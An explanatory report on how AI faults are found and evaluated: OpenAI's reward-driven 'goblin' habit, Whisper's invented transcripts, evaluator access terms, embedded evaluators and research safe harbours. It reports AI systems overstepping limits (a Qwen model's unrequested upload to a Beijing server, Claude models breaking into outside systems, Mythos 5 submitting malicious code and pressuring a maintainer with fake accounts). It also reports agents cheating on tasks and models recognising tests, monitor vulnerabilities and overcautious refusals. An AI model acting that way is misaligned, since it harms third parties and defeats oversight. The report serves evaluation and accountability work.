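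A more trivial fault in the underlying model took OpenAI months to explain. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes complaints that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar after its launch in November 2025. While the company was checking the model's verbal habits, a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch. No benchmark had revealed the increase, and it did not seem alarming.

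The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI investigated again. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per reply as the other settings. A reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage this personality tended to give higher scores to replies that mentioned creatures. The habit had then spread to replies without the Nerdy setting, and OpenAI found many examples of it in the data it used to train GPT-5.5.

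OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the same habit, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress it. Mentions of goblins do little harm, but a more serious fault could pass from one model to the next in the same way. Users could count the mentions, but only OpenAI had the training rewards needed to find the cause.

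### Whisper's invented sentences

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model with downloadable weights, in September 2022. Its own tests showed better accuracy than competing systems. The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate,

(S + I + D) / N

where S is the number of wrong words, I the number of added words, D the number of missing words and N the number of words that the speaker said. If a transcript of 1,000 words includes an invented sentence of ten words, the rate rises by one percentage point, exactly as it would for ten misspellings. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, therefore recommend that auditors count inventions separately.

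*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), an academic study, was the first large outside evaluation. It used interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. The researchers divided nearly 40 hours of speech into 13,140 segments, averaging about ten seconds, and ran them twice through OpenAI's service, in April and May 2023. To find invented text, they looked for segments whose transcripts contained extra words and differed between the two runs, then checked these by hand.

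Whisper added invented text to 187 segments, or 1.4%. Of the affected transcripts, 38% included something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence or a made-up relationship or health condition. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the others. Longer pauses made inventions more likely, and people with aphasia pause more. The true rates were probably higher, because the method missed any sentence that Whisper invented identically both times it transcribed a segment.

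None of five rival companies' services invented text on the same 187 segments. The comparison is unfair to Whisper, because the researchers chose segments on which Whisper had failed, and a rival might have failed on others. But it does show that these recordings can be transcribed without invented text.

The 2023 rates are out of date, because by December of that year only 12 of the 187 segments still produced invented text. Chance cannot explain so large a fall, since the published counts imply that 125 of the segments had failed in both earlier runs. Koenecke and colleagues think the likely cause was an update in late November, about fourteen months after release.

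Users of Whisper reported much higher rates. For *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, Burke and Schellmann (2024) interviewed a researcher who found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected. An engineer found it in about half of more than 100 hours of transcripts, and a developer found it in nearly all of his 26,000 transcripts. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*, so the article isn't independent of that study.

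The two sets of figures differ less than they seem to, because a long transcript gives the model many chances to go wrong. A 17-minute recording contains about 100 ten-second segments. If each segment has a 1.4% chance of containing invented text, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 76%. People who had run into the problem were also more likely to talk to a reporter about it.

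OpenAI advised against using Whisper where errors could affect important decisions, so it evidently knew that the model made mistakes, but it may not have known that the model invented sentences. Despite this advice, by late 2024 more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a medical scribe that a company called Nabla had built on Whisper. Nabla had fine-tuned the model on medical language and required clinicians to approve each note. But its product erased the original recording for data safety, so nobody could later compare a suspicious note with what the patient had said.

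Whisper's published weights still produce text when no one is speaking. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, ran the large-v3 version on 42 recordings of silence or faint room noise, and it wrote words for 61.9% of them. People were still downloading this version about 4.6 million times a month. Its word error rate on good recordings of speech was only 3.5%, so a developer could test it thoroughly on such recordings and find little wrong.

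Zolkepli also searched existing collections of recordings for two clear signs of failure: words where there was no speech, and long runs of repeated words. The failure rate varied greatly with the kind of recording.

| Recordings | Clips that failed |
|---|---|
| YouTube clips with heavy background noise | 54.70% |
| Meetings, recorded from a distance | 2.94% |
| Podcasts and YouTube clips, cut to the speech | 0.41% |
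| Parliamentary debates | 0.05% |
| Carefully selected readings | 0.01% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, a tester would need about four clips of the first kind but about 30,000 of the last. Tests that don't match the operational profile, the mix of inputs a system receives in use, can therefore miss a common failure. A consultation, with its pauses and background noise, may well be more like a meeting than a reading.

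Outsiders have tried several repairs. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) lists the sentences that Whisper most often invents, so that software can remove them after transcription. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a retrained version that invented nothing harmful on the recordings that had caused trouble in the aphasia study, although it repeated itself on ten of them. The repetitions had such short durations in the timestamps that a simple filter could delete them.

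Retraining can also replace one fault with another. A Malaysian group had included recordings without speech in its training data, and its best version output words for only 16.7% of Zolkepli's silent clips. But when a voice actually said phrases that Whisper often invents, such as "thank you for watching", that version transcribed only 41.1% of them correctly, compared with 69.8% for the original model. Adding spoken examples of those phrases to the training data produced a version that output words for 2.4% of the silent clips and transcribed 82.7% of the phrases correctly.

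The fault may also spread to other models. Several companies train speech models on transcripts that Whisper produced, after filtering out the invented text. Zolkepli argues that filtering cleans the training data but doesn't teach the new models to output nothing when they should, because the data rarely includes recordings whose correct transcript is blank. The argument is plausible but needs to be tested directly on those models.

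### An unrequested upload, 2026

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes a more recent fault, which the company found while security-testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model whose weights Alibaba publishes. Cohere is a Canadian rival of Alibaba that sells its own models to businesses and governments. According to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, published on 26 October 2026, Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead examined the machine it was running on and tried to send a test file to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. The test machine had no internet connection, so the attempt failed.

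The behaviour appeared in fewer than 1 in 100,000 of the model's actions. A tester would have to watch at least 300,000 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The tester would also need a record of blocked connections, because the model had written in its reasoning that it would not use external tools. At this rate, there could be up to 100 attempts a week on a service with ten million weekly actions.

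Nobody has established the cause. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that other researchers thought Alibaba had probably trained the model on practice tasks that routinely saved files to the company's own servers. If so, the model was repeating behaviour it had learned in training. Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Critics also objected that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour in a follow-up test by typing the start of a network command for it to complete. Cohere replied that the model had made the original attempt without such help. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that Cohere then published its raw records and a script for reproducing the behaviour.

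If the attempt came from the weights, as the evidence suggests, it is a base fault that anyone who runs the model could inherit. It is unknown whether Alibaba missed the fault or saw it and thought it harmless. Deployers can protect themselves by blocking the model's network access until they have a corrected version.

Unlike most deployers, Cohere stood to gain from reporting a fault in the base model, because it competes with the developer and publicity about the fault could bring it customers. Rival developers therefore have a commercial reason to test each other's models and publish the results, but also a reason to exaggerate what they find. Publishing the raw records lets others check for exaggeration.

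### The limits of incident reports

These cases prove that faults get past the tests of developers with large budgets and skilled staff, but not how often this happens. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many faults developers catch before release, which they seldom publish, and how many nobody has found yet. Comparing companies by their number of incidents would also be misleading, since a company that describes its mistakes at length looks worse than one that repairs them quietly.

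Many faults are never recorded. Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, partly because they lack legal protection and a clear way to report them. Others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several.

However, a wave of complaints does not prove a fault. In late 2023, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and the company denied that it had changed its models significantly after release (The Decoder, *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*). Outsiders could not tell who was right. Anthropic faced the same uncertainty over complaints in August 2025 and March 2026, which turned out to be correct. Some of the users who complained in 2026 felt "gaslit" by its response (Fortune, 2026).

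The published cases are also skewed towards faults that are easy to see. Anyone can recognise a Thai word in an English reply, and flattery is hard to miss when millions of people meet it in the same weekend. A wrong medicine in a fluent note is much harder to notice, and automation makes such faults harder still to catch. A user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a programmer working with Claude can spot a drop in quality and correct for it, while an automated process may carry the error through several more tasks.

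Sudden changes are easier to notice than faults that were there from the start. Anthropic's six faults all lay outside the weights and arrived in updates, so users could compare the replies with last month's. GPT-4o's flattery was a base fault, but it also arrived in an update to a product that people used every day. Users had no earlier output to compare with Whisper's invented text, so researchers needed recordings that people had already transcribed by hand to measure it. A hospital that buys its first AI scribe has no earlier output to compare either. If the model has always listed stopped medicines as current, the staff will see no decline to complain about.

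## Commissioned reviews: the terms evaluators work under and what they have found

An evaluator working under an agreement can often test a model before users have access to it. But the developer usually chooses the evaluator and decides what they can see and how long they have.

### How an evaluation under agreement runs

The developer chooses an evaluator, and the two then agree on what to examine, such as the model's abilities, the safeguards around it, or the company's written argument that the risks are acceptable. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release.

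The evaluator then receives some version of the model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, asks for a version as close as possible to the one customers will use. It also asks for one without safety filters or safety training, to learn what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

An evaluator with access to an unreleased model must keep the model secret. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that assesses the abilities and risks of advanced models, describes security audits at least once a year and automated alerts for new logins. Developers have some reason to worry about leaks. METR reports in its *Updates* that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

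The evaluator normally shows the developer a draft before publication, and the developer can ask for confidential passages to be redacted. Some evaluators then publish a full report on their own websites. In other cases, the public sees only a few lines in the system card, the document a developer issues with a new model.

Under some agreements, evaluators review a document instead of testing a model. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviews the argument. For one review in spring 2026, METR received five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Such a reviewer can find gaps in the reasoning but is unlikely to find a fault that the developer's own tests never recorded.

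### Four business days for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. SecureBio tested the model's biological abilities before the release. It reduced the scope of its work to fit the five business days OpenAI had agreed to give it, but then received only four.

These figures are public because SecureBio follows AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group that SecureBio belongs to. The standard sets minimum conditions for an evaluation and lists questions about those conditions and about conflicts of interest. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

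SecureBio has published how it applies the standard. It discloses which versions of the model it tested, with what tools and settings, for how long and with what results. It also states who paid, whether its access was adequate, and whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis. The developer may point out confidential business information but may not remove a result because it is unfavourable.

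As a rough illustration, if 20 days of random testing would give a 95% chance of finding a certain fault, cutting the time to four days at the same daily rate would lower that chance to about 45%. Skilled evaluators can do better by starting with the most likely problems, but they may spend much of the first few days getting their tests to work.

AEF-1 binds the evaluator, not the developer, so it couldn't get SecureBio more than four days for testing. But it does help readers judge how much an outside group's test of a model was worth.

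### Inside Anthropic

Some evaluators now have much more time and access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models and promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with access similar to an employee's. Reuters reported that Anthropic was developing three tiers of access.

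| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More internal information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing the redacted material.

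The team has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models (how the networks are built). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it will generally try to share details when the need is great enough. The six evaluators also work apart from their colleagues, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see their work.

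This arrangement could reveal a lot about how a model developed a fault. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) mentions that embedded evaluators can watch a model being trained and talk to the staff who make decisions about it. The audit games suggest that training data can be more useful than the weights alone. But without customer data, the team would not see the hospital's wrong notes.

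Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank examiner, METR has no legal authority to be inside the company and is there because Anthropic invited it.

### Who controls the report

The terms were still in dispute shortly before the announcement. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had also endorsed editorial independence. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to a rival. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators as they worked.

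Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

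The disagreement is hard to settle because a fact can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. Later that autumn, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The study concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

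Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious argument, since faster progress elsewhere was part of what worried METR. But the redactions also leave outsiders unable to tell whether METR read the evidence correctly.

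Evaluators may also soften a report without being told to. In the summer of 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigate. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the investigators took no payment, agreed in advance to answer seven questions, and gave OpenAI the right to redact. They said OpenAI cut nothing important to their conclusions.

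The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps, so a report written after two days would have relied on less complete data. They praised the access they eventually got. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

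Evaluators also rely on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

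The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The researchers also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. The public evidence does not show who is right about the policies, but the dispute could make other employees more cautious with evaluators.

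More than 200 researchers, including the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had already signed a public letter asking that evaluators have, at minimum, independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation.

### What METR found at Anthropic and OpenAI

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. A model is misaligned when it acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had less access than the embedded team. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

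The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

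Anthropic already knew about some of these weaknesses. Its report lists several limitations, including that models might have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than the company believes. According to the Japanese technology site @IT, Anthropic had also raised its risk rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August. The reviewers therefore mainly contributed a harsher judgement of the evidence, and did not report a new fault in a model.

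A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the risk that AI would automate AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by then. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood relative to the threshold.

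An earlier review had a clearer effect. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then wrote an updated review based on changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. An outside review can therefore improve a company's argument, but that does not make the model safer.

METR has found faults that developers had missed when it has tested their systems directly. In March 2026, one of its employees spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research reported on three weeks of similar work at OpenAI, with a similar result. These vulnerabilities were in the companies' own monitoring, so a hospital that bought access to the model would not inherit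 them.

Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems before the reviewer has read anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, its staff came across a set that the search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

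The same incidents show that outside testers can cause harm. One evaluation partner built all the tests involved. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the real internet.

### A government institute, a rival and a security company

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026. It deliberately gave the model internet access, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

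*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. When asked separately whether such an attack would be harmful, the model often answered yes, so a tester who only asked questions would have got a misleadingly good impression of it.

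*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this incident and the earlier break-ins partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic says it had described both tendencies in previous system cards. But the institute's test showed how far the model would go when it could affect real people, and Anthropic later called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

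By the end of August, Anthropic had announced changes to its security and alignment work in response to both sets of incidents. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. This makes the improvement hard to interpret, given the experiments on models that recognise tests.

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. It also saw some sycophancy in every model from both companies except OpenAI's o3. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which reduced false answers but also useful ones.

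Both companies already knew something about these problems. OpenAI had withdrawn its flattering version of GPT-4o only a few months before. It reported that GPT-5, which it released in early August, was less sycophantic and more resistant to misuse, but the release probably came too soon for the exercise to have been the main cause. The exercise may have helped mainly by letting each company try its tests on unfamiliar models. A rival also brings experienced staff and its own private tests, which few other evaluators can match. All these models are now old, but the method could work equally well with newer ones.

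The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares how often AI agents from several developers cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

The developers probably knew that their agents sometimes cheat, since models have exploited flaws in their training tasks for years. They are less likely to have known how those agents compared with rivals' agents on the same scenarios. The tracker is too new to have changed a model, but a deployer that can't fix Gemini 3.8 Flash, such as a scribe firm, can already use it to choose another model. Google's two results differ enough that deployers should check the particular model rather than rely on the developer's name. The rates may be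 quite different on a deployer's own tasks.

### Money, access and friends

Evaluators depend on developers. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations. But companies give it access to models and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

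METR has also disclosed personal ties to AI companies. It works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. It recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills a project needs against potential bias. SecureBio asks companies to cover its costs for some evaluations and discloses when they do, but it never accepts funding that depends on the results.

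Accenture has a more obvious commercial conflict. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Faculty, the consulting firm's AI business, would be its first embedded evaluator. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, so a damaging report could hurt Accenture's own sales. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict. Accenture referred NPR to those releases, and Anthropic did not respond.

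*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture for the work, although Anthropic said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are only useful if people trust them.

Anthropic says it chose Accenture because the firm knows how businesses use AI in practice, which developers and safety nonprofits tend not to know. Accenture has that knowledge because it sells AI to businesses, which is also a potential conflict of interest.

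METR, a nonprofit, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or about $200 million a year, in building capacity for embedded evaluation. An evaluator with a conflict of interest may therefore soon have far more staff than the independent ones.

The usual defence of these ties is that few people can do the work. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who previously worked in nuclear safety, said that people with the right expertise will probably have encountered the companies during their careers.

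This is a good reason to tolerate some personal ties and disclose them. It is a weaker defence of Accenture's position, because the conflict comes from a current contract, not from anyone's past career. Scarcity also creates another problem, because evaluators who trained alongside the developers' staff may share their blind spots, even if they are honest.

Pooled funding would free evaluators from having to please a paying client, but they would still need the companies' permission to see anything, as METR does now even though it takes no payment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

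### What the rules require

As of December 2026, evaluators in the United States still depend mostly on companies' promises. In late September, President Trump and the heads of several leading AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Trump has called the accord "morally binding". It has no rules on how evaluators should work, what they should see or who should choose them.

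California's SB 53 is binding, but for outside evaluation it requires only disclosure, so a developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

The EU's AI Act does not require developers to hire outside evaluators, according to NPR. The accompanying code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it commit to using qualified external evaluators for the most serious risks unless, for example, they cannot find any. The code also asks for "appropriate" access for evaluators but does not define the word, as Charnock and colleagues point out. OpenAI could therefore argue that four days was appropriate, and SecureBio could cite the 20 days in AEF-1 to argue that it was not.

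The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, has not become law. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which leaked. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes Anthropic's draft as a variation on the bill that is stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The draft would override a good deal of state law, and he doubts that passing it would be clearly better than passing nothing. If a federal law replaced California's disclosure rule without requiring developers to use evaluators, the public could know less about outside testing than it does now.

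## Researchers without a contract: permission, rewards and where reports go

Academics and journalists who have no agreement with the developer don't need its approval to publish. But they reach the model through an account that the developer can close, and the account's terms may forbid the test.

How much permission matters depends on the fault a researcher is looking for. A pharmacist who checks whether a model lists stopped medicines as current is using it much as a customer would, but a researcher testing whether it would help a fraudster has to ask for that help. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) point out in *External researcher access to closed foundation models* that safety researchers and criminals look the same to the developer when they try to exploit a model.

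### What a researcher risks

Much of the evidence on suspended accounts comes from Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and found that most prohibited the kinds of tests that had already exposed weaknesses in AI models. They knew of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research.

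They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, but they describe one case. Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, tested whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds and blocked credit cards and email addresses, so continuing the tests soon cost hundreds of dollars.

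A suspension can also halt a researcher's other projects if they depend on the same account. Longpre and colleagues think some researchers therefore choose milder subjects. Their evidence is informal and comes from people who did the research anyway, so it leaves out anyone who was put off entirely. Harrington and Vermeulen thought suspensions were fairly rare, but even a small risk may deter someone who needs the account.

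A researcher might also face a lawsuit. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or exceeds the access it allowed. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. It is unclear how far either law applies to someone who only types unusual prompts into a model.

In 2022, the US Justice Department said prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organizations, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act encourages member states to protect security researchers but, according to Harrington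 and Vermeulen, doesn't comprehensively protect them itself.

### Two safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises to people who test a model in good faith and follow stated rules. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue them. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to suspend or restrict their accounts. Researchers need both, because a company that has agreed not to sue them can still cut off their access.

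The rules would come from software security. Testers would report what they found promptly, keep the details private for an agreed time (usually 90 days), and avoid harming users or looking at other people's data. In return, the protection would cover research into any behaviour that the company's usage rules prohibit, not just security holes. The company would not be the only judge of good faith. The company could waive only its own legal claims, so a prosecutor could still bring charges. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

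Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not gain protection simply by calling themselves researchers, because it would depend on what they did, which a court could examine afterwards. A fraudster who used the model's answers and never reported the weakness would not qualify, so the threat of legal action would deter him as much as before.

This reply works better for lawsuits than for suspensions. A court can take a year to work out what someone was doing, but a developer that notices an account asking about dangerous pathogens has to decide immediately whether to close it. Longpre and colleagues suggest two solutions. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance, give them access and answer for any misuse. Or the developer could suspend an account first and offer a transparent appeal with independent reviewers. They admit that vetting could fail if developers work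 with only a few organisations or exclude critical ones. The second option avoids that problem, but the suspension interrupts honest work.

The potential harm from misuse has also grown since 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks on them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. A criminal with a protected account on such a system could do great damage before anyone checked whether they were really a researcher.

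### Who offers protection now

In February 2025, Stanford HAI reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, but Longpre and colleagues found it unclear what this covered.

In January 2026, HackerOne announced the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that any company can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it exempts good-faith research from terms that would interfere with the research and agrees not to sue the researcher. If someone else sues, the company will help make it known that the research was in good faith. The promise covers tests for "unintended outcomes" as well as security holes, so it should protect someone looking for errors in medical notes.

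The promise binds only the company that makes it, which is a serious limit when many companies share one model. If the scribe firm made it, a researcher could test the hospital's assistant with the firm's permission. But the researcher's prompts would also reach the developer, which has made no such promise and might suspend the scribe firm's account.

OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside security research, according to CyberScoop. In its bug bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, but it alone decides what counts as good faith. Longpre and colleagues objected to this condition two years earlier. The programme covers faults in Anthropic's infrastructure and code, but not harmful replies, invented facts or jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards), so the promise may not protect people who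 test for them.

OpenAI tells researchers who receive its free credits that its usage policies still apply to them. Those who think OpenAI suspended them by mistake can appeal through its help centre.

### Free credits and their conditions

Harrington and Vermeulen examined six developers in 2024, with support from the Mozilla Foundation. Four of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection) let researchers apply for subsidised use of their models. The selection process was somewhat unclear. Decisions took about four weeks at Anthropic and four to six at OpenAI. Because the developers chose which researchers to accept, they could favour research that suited their own priorities or threatened them less. Few developers had an adequate way to appeal against a suspension.

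Developers still choose which researchers to support. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), the company usually gives successful applicants $1,000 in credits and reviews applications once a month. It sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week and doesn't reply to the people it rejects. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 but reviews applications only every three months, and the credits can take another four weeks to arrive. A researcher who just misses a review could therefore wait about four months, by which time OpenAI may have replaced the model.

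Anthropic doesn't exempt participants from its usage policy, but an employee who already works closely with a participant can request an exemption for them. This gives well-connected researchers an advantage, which was another of Longpre and colleagues' complaints in 2024.

A thousand dollars may pay for the queries but not for the time spent reading the replies. If the medicine error appears in 1 of every 500 notes, the pharmacist would need to check about 1,500 notes for a 95% chance of seeing it. Generating them at ten cents each would cost $150, but comparing them with their transcripts, at five minutes a note, would take her 125 hours.

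Fellowships pay for researchers' time. OpenAI (2026) scheduled its Safety Fellowship from September 2026 to February 2027. The fellowship includes a monthly stipend and mentors from the company. Fellows cannot use OpenAI's internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from their fellowship. One result was Petri, the auditing program used in several of the experiments on access. These programmes produce useful research, but the fellows are less independent than someone who buys an ordinary account, because the company pays and advises them.

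### Models that outsiders cannot reach

Neither company's credits cover models it hasn't released to the public. Anthropic reserves those models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", whose members work under agreements like those METR and SecureBio have.

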